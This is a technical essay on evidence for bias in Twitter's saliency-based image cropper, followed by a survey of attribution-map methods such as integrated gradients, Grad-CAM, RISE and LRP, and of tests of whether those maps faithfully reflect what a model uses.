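Scores for individual faces are not enough to support Kulynych's claim that the model's internal biases "inherently translate" into under-representation when the cropper runs on real photos. For example, if an edit raises a face's maximum from 5.0 to 5.5 but the face beside it scores 6.0, the preview stays the same.

How often the rise would matter depends on its size compared with the usual differences between people. If the gap between two random faces' scores follows a bell curve centred on zero with a standard deviation of 1, adding 0.1 to one face's score increases its chance of winning from 50% to 54%, and adding 0.5 increases it to 69%. The missing size of the increase is therefore a serious omission, because a bias could appear in every face and still decide very few crops.

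The direct test is to place the original face beside a fixed set of neighbours, count how often it wins, and then do the same with the edited face. Using the same neighbours both times also controls for the changes in preference that Yee and colleagues saw when they joined photos.

Other studies used images with more than one face, and they support parts of Kulynych's result. HALT AI, the runner-up in the contest, found that the cropper rarely chose people with white hair in multi-face images, and Twitter treated this as confirmation of the preference for youth. But white hair is only one sign of age, and its effect might come from its brightness against the background. In Thong and colleagues' paired portraits, light faces with a red hue did best, which fits a preference for lighter or warmer skin. Women's photos also had an advantage over men's in Twitter's own audit. These tests don't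 provide comparable support for the preference for slimmer faces.

Kulynych worked with generated faces, and the comparison with a beauty filter describes how their appearance changed. Headlines about "beauty filters" therefore also go beyond his evidence, as does Engadget's statement, based on a CNET report, that he discovered that photo beauty filters skew the scores. Phone apps that smooth skin and enlarge eyes might well have the same effect on real portraits. An easy way to find out would be to score a few hundred selfies before and after running them through one of these apps.

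### From a higher score to human eyes

Whether people would look more at the edited faces is a separate matter, and optimisation makes it harder to judge from the score. Suppose the change in score that an edit produces is *H* + *e*. *H* is the change that a perfect model of human gaze would predict, and *e* is this model's error. A program that searches for the highest score favours edits with a large *H* and edits with a large *e* alike. If *H* and *e* vary independently and follow bell curves around zero, the share of the rise that one should expect to be real is

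σ*H*² / (σ*H*² + σ*e*²)

where σ*H* and σ*e* are their standard deviations over the edits that the program can choose from.

To take invented numbers, the effect of photographic adjustments on people might have a standard deviation of 2 and the model's error a standard deviation of 1, in which case 80% of the rise is real. Faint noise has almost no effect on people, so the standard deviations might be 0.1 and 2, and only about a quarter of one percent of the rise would be real. The choice of edit matters this much even though the model is the same in both cases. Noise edits vary far more in the model's error than in their effect on people, so the program selects mostly for error.

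Generated faces probably lie between these extremes. They look like people, which rules out the crudest ways of raising the score. But a generator can vary skin texture and fine contrast in ways that a network may respond to more strongly than a person would, and Twitter's network was not trained on generated images. The model in *Modeling Saliency Dataset Bias* did much worse on unfamiliar datasets, even though they contained ordinary photos that nobody had selected for high scores.

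GANalyze, which Goetschalckx and colleagues published in 2019, shows how to check whether a rise in a predicted score carries over to people. The method was designed to make generated images more memorable, using a neural network that predicts how likely people are to remember a picture. If *z* is the latent code of an image, GANalyze learns one direction θ such that moving to *z* + αθ raises the predicted memorability by about α. The same direction has to work for many images, so the method cannot exploit the peculiarities of each one separately. The researchers then tested the edited images in a memory game in which some pictures were repeated. Players recognised the repeats more often when the images had been moved further in the memorable direction, so the predicted rise carried over to people at least in part.

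Success in predicting memorability does not show that predictions of gaze are also right, but the same experimental design would be easy to adapt to gaze. Viewers would see Kulynych's original and edited faces, each next to the same neighbour, and an eye tracker would measure whether the edited version attracts more fixations.

People might react differently to generated faces than to photographs. In *A generative model to manipulate the memorability of face images*, Berman, Uddenberg and colleagues therefore tested whether memorability scores for 1,004 StyleGAN2 faces were similar to those for real faces before they altered any faces.

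Without eye-tracking data for the edited faces, the origin of the preferences also remains uncertain. Twitter concluded from the contest that the biases seem to be in the saliency model itself and are often learned from its training data. If viewers in the training data did look longer at young, slim faces, the model may have reproduced that pattern. But the make-up and lighting in those photographs could also explain the preference, as could distillation or pruning. Scoring the same pairs of faces with DeepGaze II, the unpruned network and the deployed one would show at which stage the preference appears, without recruiting new viewers.

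## How attribution maps are computed, and what each one estimates

Attribution maps are meant to estimate which pixels in a particular photo gave a face the highest score. Comparing networks can't show this, though it could show at which stage a preference for one kind of face appears. Researchers developed most attribution methods for image classifiers, but the methods only need an output that is a single number. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, point out that this output can be a class score, a word in a caption or anything else with a gradient. For a cropper, it could be the saliency score at one location, *S*(*x*, *i*), or the predicted maximum saliency, *M*(*x*). Below, *f*(*x*) is the number to explain and *x*ⱼ is the value of pixel *j*.

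### The plain gradient

If a classifier's score for "dog" were a weighted sum of pixel values, the weights would show how much each pixel counts. A deep network is not a weighted sum, but Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, use the fact that it behaves almost like one for very small changes to a given photo *x*⁰:

*f*(*x*) ≈ *f*(*x*⁰) + Σ *g*ⱼ (*x*ⱼ − *x*⁰ⱼ), where *g*ⱼ = ∂*f*/∂*x*ⱼ at *x*⁰

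Backpropagation calculates derivatives layer by layer from the output back to the input, which gives the rates *g*ⱼ for all pixels in one pass. A colour pixel has three values and therefore three rates, and Simonyan and colleagues keep the one with the largest magnitude. The resulting map has the same resolution as the photo. They differentiate the "dog" score before the softmax rather than the probability after it, because the probability can also rise when the scores for other labels fall.

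"Deep Inside Convolutional Networks" used saliency maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 contest, on the expectation that the pixels that most affected the class score would lie on the object. With five guesses per photo, its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner. Its network had learned only from image labels, not object locations.

The gradient fails as an attribution when the score has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-input example, *f*(*x*) = 1 − max(0, 1 − *x*), which rises from 0 to 1 as *x* goes from 0 to 1 and then stays at 1. At *x* = 2 the gradient is 0, although *x* alone determines the output.

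Taking the gradients' magnitudes also discards their signs, so the map doesn't show whether brightening a pixel would raise or lower the score. Raw gradients are noisy. SmoothGrad, one of the methods tested in *Playing the network backward* (2026), reduces the noise by averaging the gradients from several copies of the photo, each with random noise added.

### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan and colleagues avoid the flat region by starting somewhere else. They choose a baseline image *x*′, usually a black one, and fade gradually from it to the photo. At each stage they compute the gradient, and at the end they multiply each pixel's average gradient by the total change in that pixel:

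IGⱼ = (*x*ⱼ − *x*′ⱼ) × ∫₀¹ ∂*f*(*x*′ + α(*x* − *x*′))/∂*x*ⱼ dα

Here α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the photo. The attribution values add up to *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′), a property called completeness. If a classifier gives "dog" a probability of 0.9 for the photo and 0 for the black image, the pixels' attribution values add up to 0.9. Programs approximate the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which usually brings the total within 5% of *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*′). Comparing the total with this difference shows whether more steps are needed.

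The inventors of integrated gradients argued that it was the only method of its kind to satisfy certain reasonable requirements, such as giving equal values to inputs that play identical roles. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that later work found counterexamples to the uniqueness claims. It then gives four sets of requirements that do single out the method within a class of attribution methods.

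The user still has to choose a baseline. Sundararajan and colleagues recommend an image that contains no signal and that the model scores close to zero, and say that both a black image and random noise qualify. The choice matters because a pixel with the same value in the baseline and the photo always gets an attribution of 0. With a black baseline, a perfectly black pupil gets 0 even if the model depends on it heavily.

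### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM attributes the output to a convolutional network's feature maps instead of its pixels. It usually takes the maps from the last convolutional layer, whose filters respond to complex patterns but still record where each pattern occurs. If *A*ₖ(*i*) is the value of feature map *k* at location *i*, and there are *Z* locations, the method first averages the gradient over each map to get a weight:

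*w*ₖ = (1/*Z*) Σᵢ ∂*f*/∂*A*ₖ(*i*)

It then adds up the weighted feature maps and sets negative totals to zero:

*L*(*i*) = max(0, Σₖ *w*ₖ *A*ₖ(*i*))

A location gets a high value if it contains features that tend to raise the score. The map is coarse. For VGG networks it has 14 by 14 cells, each covering about 16 by 16 pixels of a 224 by 224 pixel photo. Grad-CAM can show that the cat matters for the label "tiger cat" but not that the stripes do. Selvaraju and colleagues get finer detail by multiplying the map by a pixel-level map.

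In a localisation test on one VGG network, boxes drawn from Grad-CAM maps were wrong for 56.5% of images, compared with 61.1% for boxes from the plain gradient. This test measures how well each map finds objects, but the classifier may have relied on something else. Grad-CAM sets negative totals to zero, which helps it find objects but hides anything that lowers the score. Because its weights are gradients, Grad-CAM also gives zeros when the score has levelled off.

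### Covering parts of the image

An older and more direct approach, which *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013) applied to classifiers, is to cover part of the image and run the model again. The attribution value of a region *U* is the resulting drop in the output:

*O*(*U*) = *f*(*x*) − *f*(*x* with *U* covered)

Covering a photo of 224 by 224 pixels one pixel at a time would take 50,176 runs of the model. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026) notes that researchers commonly cover patches of 5 by 5 or 10 by 10 pixels instead, which divides the number of runs by the number of pixels in a patch. The larger patches need only about 500 runs, but the map cannot show anything smaller than a patch.

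Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, cover many parts at once, at random. Each mask *m*ₙ has a value between 0 and 1 for every pixel, and multiplying the photo by the mask dims some areas and leaves others visible. The attribution value of a pixel is the average output over masks that keep it, which one can estimate from *N* random masks:

*R*ⱼ ≈ (1/(*N p*)) Σₙ *f*(*x* ⊙ *m*ₙ) *m*ₙ(*j*)

Here *p* is the average value of the masks, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Each mask starts as a small grid of random zeros and ones, which is enlarged smoothly and shifted by a random distance. Switching individual pixels on and off instead could act like an adversarial attack, and there would be far too many possible masks to sample well.

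RISE does not need access to the model's internals. In one example, a classifier predicted that a photo of sheep also contained a cow, and the RISE map for "cow" was brightest on a black sheep.

The weakness of both methods is that covering part of an image can introduce new features as well as hide existing ones. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the visible part of a picture is oval, a classifier may take it for a balloon. Similarly, the score can drop because the covered image looks unusual rather than because the classifier needed what was hidden.

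### The same function, four sets of values

Suppose a photo contains two details, *x*₁ and *x*₂, either of which is enough to bring the output to its highest possible value:

*f*(*x*₁, *x*₂) = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

Both details are present, so the inputs are (1, 1) and the output is 1.

The gradient is 0 for both inputs. The inputs sum to 2, well above the limit of 1, so a small change to either doesn't affect the output. Removing one input at a time also gives each an attribution of 0, because *f*(0, 1) and *f*(1, 0) are both still 1.

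Integrated gradients with a baseline of (0, 0) averages the gradients along the points (α, α) as α goes from 0 to 1. The output at each point is min(1, 2α), so the gradient for each input is 1 until α reaches 0.5 and 0 after that, which averages to 0.5. Each detail therefore gets 0.5, and the two attributions add up to the full output of 1.

If RISE keeps each of the two details half the time, both get a value of 1, because the output is 1 whenever at least one is present. A third detail with no effect would get 0.75, the average output over all masks. RISE values therefore mean little on their own and have to be compared with each other.

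All of these values are correct. The gradient measures sensitivity to a small change, and single removal measures the effect of removing one input. Integrated gradients give each input a share of the difference from a baseline, and RISE gives the average output when an input is kept. Removing both details lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the zeros do not mean that neither detail matters.

The attributions from integrated gradients depend on the baseline too. With a baseline of (0.5, 0.5), where the output is already 1, the method would also give 0 and 0.

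Even methods that divide up the same total can disagree. An input's Shapley value, a concept from game theory, is its average contribution when the inputs are added one at a time, taken over all possible orders. In the example above, the Shapley values are also 0.5 and 0.5. But the two methods differ on another example from Sundararajan and colleagues, min(*x*₁, *x*₂) at the point (1, 3) with a baseline of zero. Integrated gradients give the whole output to *x*₁, which is the smaller input all along the path, while Shapley values give half to each. The researchers call a preference for either result "somewhat subjective".

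### Testing the contrast explanation

An attribution map that kept the signs could help test whether contrast explains the preferences of Twitter's model, as Yee and colleagues suspected.

In a simple model, a face of brightness *a* on a background of brightness *b* has the score |*a* − *b*|. For a light face on a dark background, the gradient is +1 for the face and −1 for the background, so brightening the background would lower the score. For a dark face on a white background, both signs are reversed. A model that favoured light skin regardless of background would instead have a positive gradient on the face in both photos. Checking whether the signs change with the background can therefore show whether a model favours contrast or light skin. A map of magnitudes, like that of Simonyan and colleagues, would be 1 everywhere in the contrast example and would not show the change.

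Integrated gradients are harder to use here because the attributions depend on the baseline. Suppose *a* = 0.8 and *b* = 0, a light face on black, with a score of 0.8. From a black baseline, the face gets 0.8 and the background gets 0. From a white baseline, the face gets −0.2 and the background gets 1.0. Both pairs add up to 0.8, but the black baseline makes it look as if only the face matters, while the white baseline makes it look as if the score comes entirely from the background. Most of the celebrity photos in Twitter's audit had dark backgrounds, so the usual black baseline would hide the background's contribution in the photos that prompted the suspicion.

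### When the focal point moves

A map of *M* has the further difficulty that covering or fading part of a photo can move the focal point. Suppose Ana's face produces a peak of 5.0 and Ben's a peak of 4.7, and covering a face lowers its peak to 0 without affecting the other. If each method treats the two peaks as its inputs, with a baseline of 0, it attributes *M* as follows:

| Method | Ana | Ben |
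|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 1 | 0 |
| Covering one face | 0.3 | 0 |
| Integrated gradients | 5.0 | 0 |
| RISE, each face kept half the time | 5.0 | 4.85 |

Covering Ana removes her entire peak, but *M* falls by only 0.3 because the focal point moves to Ben. The drop therefore measures her lead over Ben, and we can learn almost nothing from it about how strongly the model responds to her. Ben scores high under RISE because his peak is the maximum whenever a mask hides Ana, even though hers is the maximum in the unmasked photo.

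Integrated gradients can run into the same problem on a real photo. A black image has a focal point too, probably near the middle because of centre bias, and the focal point may jump several times as the photo fades in. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn show that the method handles functions with a maximum in them consistently, giving the same values as for smooth approximations. The attributions still sum to *M*(*x*) − *M*(*x*′), but if the focal point jumps, the map combines explanations of the scores at several places. The method's inventors also recommend a baseline with a score close to zero, and *M*(*x*′) isn't close to zero if the scores are normalised.

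The remedy is to find the focal point in the original photo and always explain the score at that location. Covering Ana then gives 5.0, as expected.

But people who complained about the cropper mostly wanted to know why one face had beaten another. For that, the number to explain is the difference between the two peaks. This also removes the effect of normalisation. In a model like DeepGaze II, if *s* is the part of the score computed from the picture and *b* is now the centre bias, the difference in log probability between Ana's peak and Ben's is

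log *p*(Ana) − log *p*(Ben) = [*s*(Ana) − *s*(Ben)] + [log *b*(Ana) − log *b*(Ben)]

The softmax denominator is the same for both faces, so it cancels out when they are compared. The centre-bias term does not depend on the pixels, so no attribution map can show it. If Ana scores higher partly because she is nearer the middle, the map will explain only the rest of the difference. Swapping the two faces would show the effect of position.

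Grad-CAM must be modified to explain the score at a single location. Suppose one feature map has the value 1 at both Ana's and Ben's faces, and Ana's score depends only on the value at her own face. The gradient of her score is 1 at her face and 0 at Ben's, so the average over these two locations is 0.5. Grad-CAM multiplies the whole map by this average and therefore highlights both faces equally. Multiplying each value by the gradient at its own location instead gives 1 for Ana and 0 for Ben.

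Twitter's released program does not readily provide gradients, so the practical choice is between covering patches and RISE. The usual grey patches are particularly risky here because a grey square stands out in a photo and might itself get a high saliency score. Blurring the region or filling it with nearby colours would reduce this risk.

### What gaze-prediction models have learned

Studies of gaze-prediction models have mostly looked at the features inside the network, without attributing a score to pixels. *What Catches the Eye?* (2018) said it was still unclear why these models performed so well. In *Deep saliency*, He and Pugeault (2018) set the value of a single artificial neuron by hand and worked backwards to the image pattern it responds to. This shows what the neuron can detect, but not what determined the score for a given photo.

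In *Understanding and Visualizing Deep Visual Saliency Models*, He, Tavakoli and colleagues (2019) measured how training on gaze changes such features. They added one layer to the object-recognition network VGG-16 so that it output a gaze map, and labelled the regions people had looked at in 700 photos as heads, text, vehicles and so on. For each category, they averaged the NSS of the ten feature maps in the last layer that best matched the fixations. Training on SALICON, which Twitter also used, raised this average from 1.21 to as much as 3.38 for people's heads, but only from 1.10 to 1.38 for text. Even the feature map that responded best to text also responded to heads.

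Twitter's model nevertheless put its focal point on sponsors' logos in many red-carpet photos. It is a different network, but even in the same network, a general tendency to score heads highly would not guarantee that the focal point lands on a head in every photo.

He and colleagues also tested existing models on 80 artificial images in which one item stands out, for instance by its colour or orientation. DeepGaze II's scores on the odd item were on average 1.66 standard deviations above the image's mean. Two older models without deep networks reached 2.57 and 3.65. In VGG-16, an earlier layer responded clearly to the odd item, with an average of 2.12 for its ten best feature maps. The last layer reached only 0.38, and training on gaze never raised it above 0.98. The researchers suggest this is because the training photos contain nothing like these patterns.

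An item can stand out sharply to people and still get a modest score, which complicates the contrast explanation but doesn't refute it. Contrast around an eye may help a network detect a face, whereas a tilted bar among upright ones is not part of any object the network has learned to recognise.

Chen, Jiang and Zhao (2023), in *What Do Deep Saliency Models Learn about Visual Attention?*, went further and estimated how much each kind of content raises or lowers the score. They modified gaze-prediction models so that the score at each location became a weighted sum,

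*S* = Σ *W*ⱼ αⱼ

where αⱼ is the probability that pattern *j*, one of 1,000 learned patterns, is present there, and *W*ⱼ is its weight. They then matched the patterns to labelled objects, actions and attributes in a large photo collection. Faces, animals, vehicles, text and actions such as jumping had positive weights, while sky, pavement and carpet had negative ones. A model can therefore give a face a high score partly by recognising that everything around it is background.

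The weights also depended on the training data. A model trained on MIT1003 gave faces and other social cues less weight than one trained on SALICON. In models trained on data from half a second, three seconds and five seconds of viewing, the weight shifted from people and actions towards a wider range of content, including vehicles, animals and colours, as viewing time increased.

These weights are averages over many photos and reflect how often a pattern overlaps with a labelled object, so anything that usually appears with faces can share their weight. The weights are least informative for the photos that caused the Twitter dispute. Chen and colleagues found that models often fail when a picture contains several objects of the same kind, such as a group of elephants, because the patterns are almost the same for each. Two portraits side by side may pose the same problem. The weight for faces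 explains why both portraits score higher than the white space between them, but not why one scores higher than the other. An attribution map of the difference between their scores would be more useful for that.

### Transformers and vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

The older methods are still in use. The comparison in *Playing the network backward* includes the plain gradient, integrated gradients with a black baseline, and KernelSHAP, which estimates Shapley values by altering the input and fitting a simple model to the results. The textbook chapter *Saliency Maps* groups current methods by whether they use only gradients or compare the image with a baseline.

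Transformers do not always meet the assumptions behind these attribution methods. *HiLRP* (2026) points out, for example, that Grad-CAM needs a final feature map laid out like the image. Attention rollout, which was designed for transformers, combines the attention weights from successive layers. It adds the identity matrix at each layer because part of every patch's representation passes through unchanged. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compares attention rollout with Grad-CAM and with a transformer version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP).

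LRP divides the output among the inputs to the last layer, then divides each share, called relevance, among the inputs to the layer before, and so on back to the image. The total stays the same at every layer. Transformers make this difficult because they multiply attention weights by values, and both are calculated from the image. AttnLRP (2024) splits the relevance between the two factors and also passes it back through the softmax that produced the weights.

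Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can still fail to account for all the relevance. *HiLRP* reports that two existing versions preserve total relevance only in transformers where every patch can exchange information with every other. In other designs, they either stop at a layer they don't support or lose relevance without warning. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) finds that AttnLRP gives no relevance to positional encodings, the numbers that encode each patch's position. On image classifiers, maps made only from the relevance of these encodings performed about as well as AttnLRP's. Position can matter as well as appearance, as with centre bias in a gaze-prediction model.

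Vision-language models answer questions about images in text, so anyone computing a map must choose which part of the answer to explain. The models produce text in small pieces called tokens, each with its own probability, so each token can have its own map. *GLIMPSE* (2025) computes these maps and merges them into one for the whole answer. In one example, a model asked about the food in some dishes mentions noodles, but the map for that word highlights an area without any. The paper concludes that the image does not support the word, though an error in the map could produce the same result. *Where MLLMs Attend and What They Rely On* (2025) also makes maps for single words and whole sentences, including descriptions of things that aren't in the picture.

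Integrated gradients also work for models that take both images and text. *Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) uses a baseline that replaces the image with a black one and the user's text with filler tokens, then compares how much of the attribution falls on the image and on the text. It uses eight steps, well below the 20 to 300 that Sundararajan and colleagues found sufficient, so it would be important to check that the attributions sum to the difference between the model's outputs for the actual input and the baseline.

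The logit lens requires less computation. It converts the model's internal description of each image patch directly into scores for possible words, and the patch's attribution value is its score for the word being explained. According to *Evidence Recomposition and Predictive Context Residualization for Visual Attribution* (2025), the resulting maps can be fragmented, because each patch's description already contains information from other patches, and the preceding words can also interfere. To address this, the paper combines maps from several ways of dividing the image into patches.

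The compute needed for attribution becomes a problem when a model writes a long chain of reasoning before it answers. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) describes AttnLRP as more faithful than methods that use only forward passes, but computationally demanding because it needs a full backward pass. Averaging the attention weights takes much less compute.

Long reasoning also makes it harder to trace an answer to the image. A model may read a number from a chart, write it down, and later use the written number in a calculation. An attribution map for the final answer could then be bright on the written number and dark on the chart. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026) finds that existing methods tend to underestimate the image's contribution in such cases, because they follow only some of the paths from the image through the intermediate text to the answer.

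## Tests of whether an attribution map shows what a model uses

An attribution map is faithful if it reflects what the model uses, and plausible if it looks right to a person. A map can be one without the other. *Explanation of Face Recognition via Saliency Maps* (2023) points out that a program could draw a bright spot in the middle of every face without ever running the face-recognition model, and its maps would look plausible. If a classifier recognises boats by the water around them, a faithful map is bright on the water and looks wrong. Researchers have therefore looked for tests that do not depend on a map's appearance.

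### Replacing the trained weights

Everything a network has learned is in its weights, so a map that stays the same when random numbers replace the weights cannot show what the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomised the weights of Inception v3, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of labelled photos, in 17 steps from the output to the input. After each step they compared the new maps with the originals. They also randomised each layer on its own, and tested smaller networks that classify handwritten digits and items of clothing.

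The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed a lot. Guided backpropagation failed, because its maps stayed almost the same however many layers the researchers randomised. It is a variant of the gradient for networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative. When passing gradients back through each ReLU, it also sets negative gradients to zero, which gives cleaner maps. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a Grad-CAM map by a guided-backpropagation map to add fine detail, failed too.

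The result for integrated gradients depended on whether the comparison included the signs of the attributions. After several steps of randomisation, a viewer could still see the bird from the photo in the map, and the ranking of pixels by magnitude stayed similar. With signs included, the rank correlation with the original map fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. With a black baseline, the method multiplies an averaged gradient by the pixel's brightness, so even a random gradient leaves an outline of the picture.

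In a further test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a picture of a 3 might have the label 7. Their network memorised these labels, reaching over 95% accuracy on the training images but doing no better than guessing on new ones. Guided backpropagation still gave positive values to most of a digit's strokes, as though the network had used the digit's shape to choose its answer.

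Adebayo and colleagues explain part of this with a network that has a single 3 by 3 filter followed by ReLUs. The gradient at a pixel depends only on which of the nine nearby ReLUs are active. In a uniform area the same ones are active everywhere, so the gradient is constant, but it changes at an edge because different ones are active there. An untrained network can therefore produce something like an edge drawing, which for a photo of a bird looks like a good explanation of the label "bird".

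### Can randomisation rank the methods?

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the task may cause a trained network and a random one to produce the same map, even if the method for computing the maps is good. For example, a picture of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained network and a random network that responds to any shape will both produce a map of the digit.

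They therefore designed tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they added shapes such as rectangles to the digit pictures, then trained one network to name the digit and another to identify the added shape. Both reached 99% accuracy. Guided backpropagation highlighted the digit for one network and the shape for the other, and both maps differed from those of a random network. The researchers judged this by looking at example maps, without similarity scores, but they knew which part of the picture each map should highlight. They conclude that the randomisation test, done carefully, may be too weak to separate guided backpropagation from the plain gradient.

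Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) found in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that the methods with the best randomisation scores did worse in a test that blurred the regions they ranked highest. On 1,000 ImageNet photos, guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP clearly beat the plain gradient and integrated gradients at finding regions that lowered the classifier's score when blurred.

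One reason is that noise scores well in the randomisation test. Researchers often compare the maps with the structural similarity index, which includes the factor

(2σ*AB* + *C*) / (σ*A*² + σ*B*² + *C*)

Here σ*AB* is the covariance of the two maps in a small patch, σ*A*² and σ*B*² are their variances, and *C* is a small constant. Two maps of unrelated noise have a covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that draws random dots would therefore get an excellent score. Gradients in deep networks look much like noise, which helps them pass the test.

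Randomising from the top also leaves much of the network's behaviour intact. If the lower layers barely respond to a lake's smooth surface, the layers above them can't make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should stay dark there. Strong signals also tend to survive. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a unit with random weights, and one group's values are ten times the other's. The chance that the weaker group contributes more in the same direction is only about 3%, by a theorem in the paper. Some networks also have skip connections, which copy a layer's input past that layer. Randomising the layer may then hardly change the output, in which case the map should hardly change either.

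*Evaluations and Methods for Explanation through Robustness Analysis* (2020) reports a small result that supports this. Randomising only a network's last layer left a rank correlation between old and new maps of 0.30 for the plain gradient and 0.49 for removing one input at a time. The second method's maps changed less, even though it gets every value by running the model and so must depend on it.

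Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a pass-or-fail check, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. They suggest leaving out the parts of the image to which the lower layers do not respond, and the part of the map that comes through skip connections. Both changes are hard to define for networks in general. Randomising from the input upwards may also work better, because it destroys the strong signals at their source.

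Later papers have tried several versions of the randomisation test. *Explainable embeddings with Distance Explainer* (2025) randomised a network from the top, from the bottom and one layer at a time. The correlation with the original map never exceeded 0.30 when randomisation started from either end, but it ranged from 0.10 to 0.92 for single layers. The choice of similarity measure also affects the result. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), the maps before and after randomisation were more similar under ordinary correlation than under rank correlation. The face-recognition paper from 2023 replaced the network's weights with those of a network trained for other vision tasks, and the maps no longer made sense. A program that always marks the middle of the face would fail this test because its maps would not change.

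### Removing pixels

Deletion tests change the image but not the model. The researcher removes the pixels with the highest attribution values first and records the model's output as more of the image disappears. If the map is faithful, the output should fall quickly. Suppose a photo has four patches and the output starts at 0.9. Removing the patches in the order given by one map might produce outputs of 0.9, 0.3, 0.1, 0 and 0, an average of 0.26. Another map's order might produce 0.9, 0.8, 0.7, 0.2 and 0, an average of 0.52, which is worse. Insertion tests start from an empty or blurred image and add the highest-ranked pixels first, so a high average is better.

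Both tests use only how the map ranks the pixels, so a map that splits the credit between two patches 51% to 49% gets the same score as one that splits it 98% to 2%.

Researchers now routinely run such tests on transformers. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (2026) removes an image's 196 patches one by one, first in descending and then in ascending order of importance, and subtracts the first run's average score from the second's, so higher is better. On ImageNet, the difference was 0.27 for attention rollout, 0.34 for LRP and 0.38 for the paper's own method, BiCAM. *Tracing the Evidence* tested a vision-language model on questions about images. For correct answers, the deletion score, where lower is better, was 0.43 for attention rollout, 0.38 for AttnLRP and 0.34 for the paper's own method. Insertion scores were similar for correct and incorrect answers, so these maps seem no less faithful when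 the model is wrong.

New attribution methods usually score best in the papers that introduce them. In *Learn to Rank* (2026), this is partly because training optimises the maps for the same kind of test later used to evaluate them. The paper therefore also evaluates them on measures not used in training, and reports an advantage there too.

Scoring better than a random map is only weak evidence that a map shows what a model uses. *Transferring Visual Explainability from Self-Explaining to Prediction-Only Vision Transformers via Task Arithmetic* (2025) scored several kinds of map on one model's predictions. Random maps scored worst on every measure, below even maps computed for a different model. Two models that correctly recognise a dog probably both use the part of the image that shows the dog, so a map can score fairly well by highlighting the dog without reflecting how either model recognises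 it.

Some versions of the test measure mostly noise. *Does Explainability Transfer?* compares 13 methods on eight networks. One of its measures, faithfulness correlation, removes 20 random sets of 224 pixels from each image, one set at a time, and checks whether the output falls more when the removed pixels have higher attribution values. Averaged over 1,000 images, the correlations lie between −0.07 and 0.09, and a statistical test detects no difference between the methods.

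The settings probably explain much of this. Each removal affects less than half a percent of an image's 50,176 pixels. If the attribution values and the output changes were unrelated, correlations from 20 trials would have a standard deviation of about 0.23, close to the benchmark's typical figure of 0.234. The averages over all images are somewhat further from zero than would be expected by chance, but no method's average has the same sign for all eight networks.

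*The Meta-Evaluation Problem in Explainable AI* (2023) proposes testing the measures used to evaluate explanations. Its program, MetaQuantus, adds noise to the images or to the model's weights. A good measure should give nearly the same scores when the noise is slight and clearly different scores when it is disruptive.

### Retraining and repainting

Deletion tests share a weakness with the attribution methods that cover parts of an image. A photo with thousands of grey pixels is unusual, and that alone may lower the model's output.

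ROAR, short for "remove and retrain", deals with this by removing the highest-ranked pixels from every training and test image and training a new network on the results. Because the new network is trained on images with missing pixels, a drop in its accuracy means that the removed pixels contained information about the label. But the drop doesn't show what the original network used. Suppose a classifier recognises buses by their windows, and a faithful map highlights the windows. After ROAR removes them, the new network learns to recognise buses by their wheels and its accuracy stays the same, so the map gets a bad score even though it correctly shows what the original classifier used.

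The gaps left by the removed pixels can also reveal the label. If a map traces the outline of each cat exactly, removing those pixels leaves a cat-shaped hole, from which the new network can learn to recognise cats. Retraining Twitter's cropper would also produce a different model, but users wanted to know about the one that had cropped their photos.

Another solution is to fill the gaps with something realistic. Binder and colleagues pasted in patches from a blurred copy of the photo, which keeps the colours and removes the texture. An inpainting model can make the fill more realistic by generating plausible content for the missing area. To find out whether McConnell's glasses attracted the focal point, one could have such a model repaint the area around his eyes without the glasses. But if one removed an eye, the model would probably paint in another, so the score would stay about the same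 and the eye would seem unimportant.

The score in a removal test depends on what replaces the removed parts of the image, and Binder and colleagues count this among the weaknesses of such tests. They still see an advantage over randomisation tests, because removal tests are run on the trained model that people will use.

### Planting the answer

Nobody knows what the correct map looks like for an ordinary photo, so some researchers construct images for which it is known. For one of their tasks, Yona and Greenfeld joined photos in pairs, such as an espresso and a baboon. One photo in each pair came from a group of five classes that included espresso, and its class was the label. The other photo was irrelevant. In their examples, the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted only the relevant photo after training, whereas maps from a random network covered both photos.

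This test works only if the network relies on the planted feature. The digit networks were 99% accurate, so they almost certainly did. The network for the photo pairs was about 77% accurate, so the irrelevant half may have influenced its answer for some images. A map that highlighted that half would then be correct.

Larger benchmarks use computer-generated scenes. CLEVR-XAI has questions about simple geometric objects, so the question determines which object is relevant. FunnyBirds shows artificial birds whose parts researchers can remove without leaving a hole, which avoids the problem with grey pixels. According to *Does Explainability Transfer?*, FunnyBirds covers convolutional networks and the original type of vision transformer, while CLEVR-XAI covers only convolutional networks. A method that does well on these generated images may still fail on real photos, such as those of crowded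 streets.

A compromise is to combine real photos of different classes in a grid and measure how much of the map for "dog" falls on the dog photo. *DAVE* (2026) uses this grid test on vision transformers, together with pixel deletion. But classifiers rarely see such collages in training, so the test shares some of deletion's weakness.

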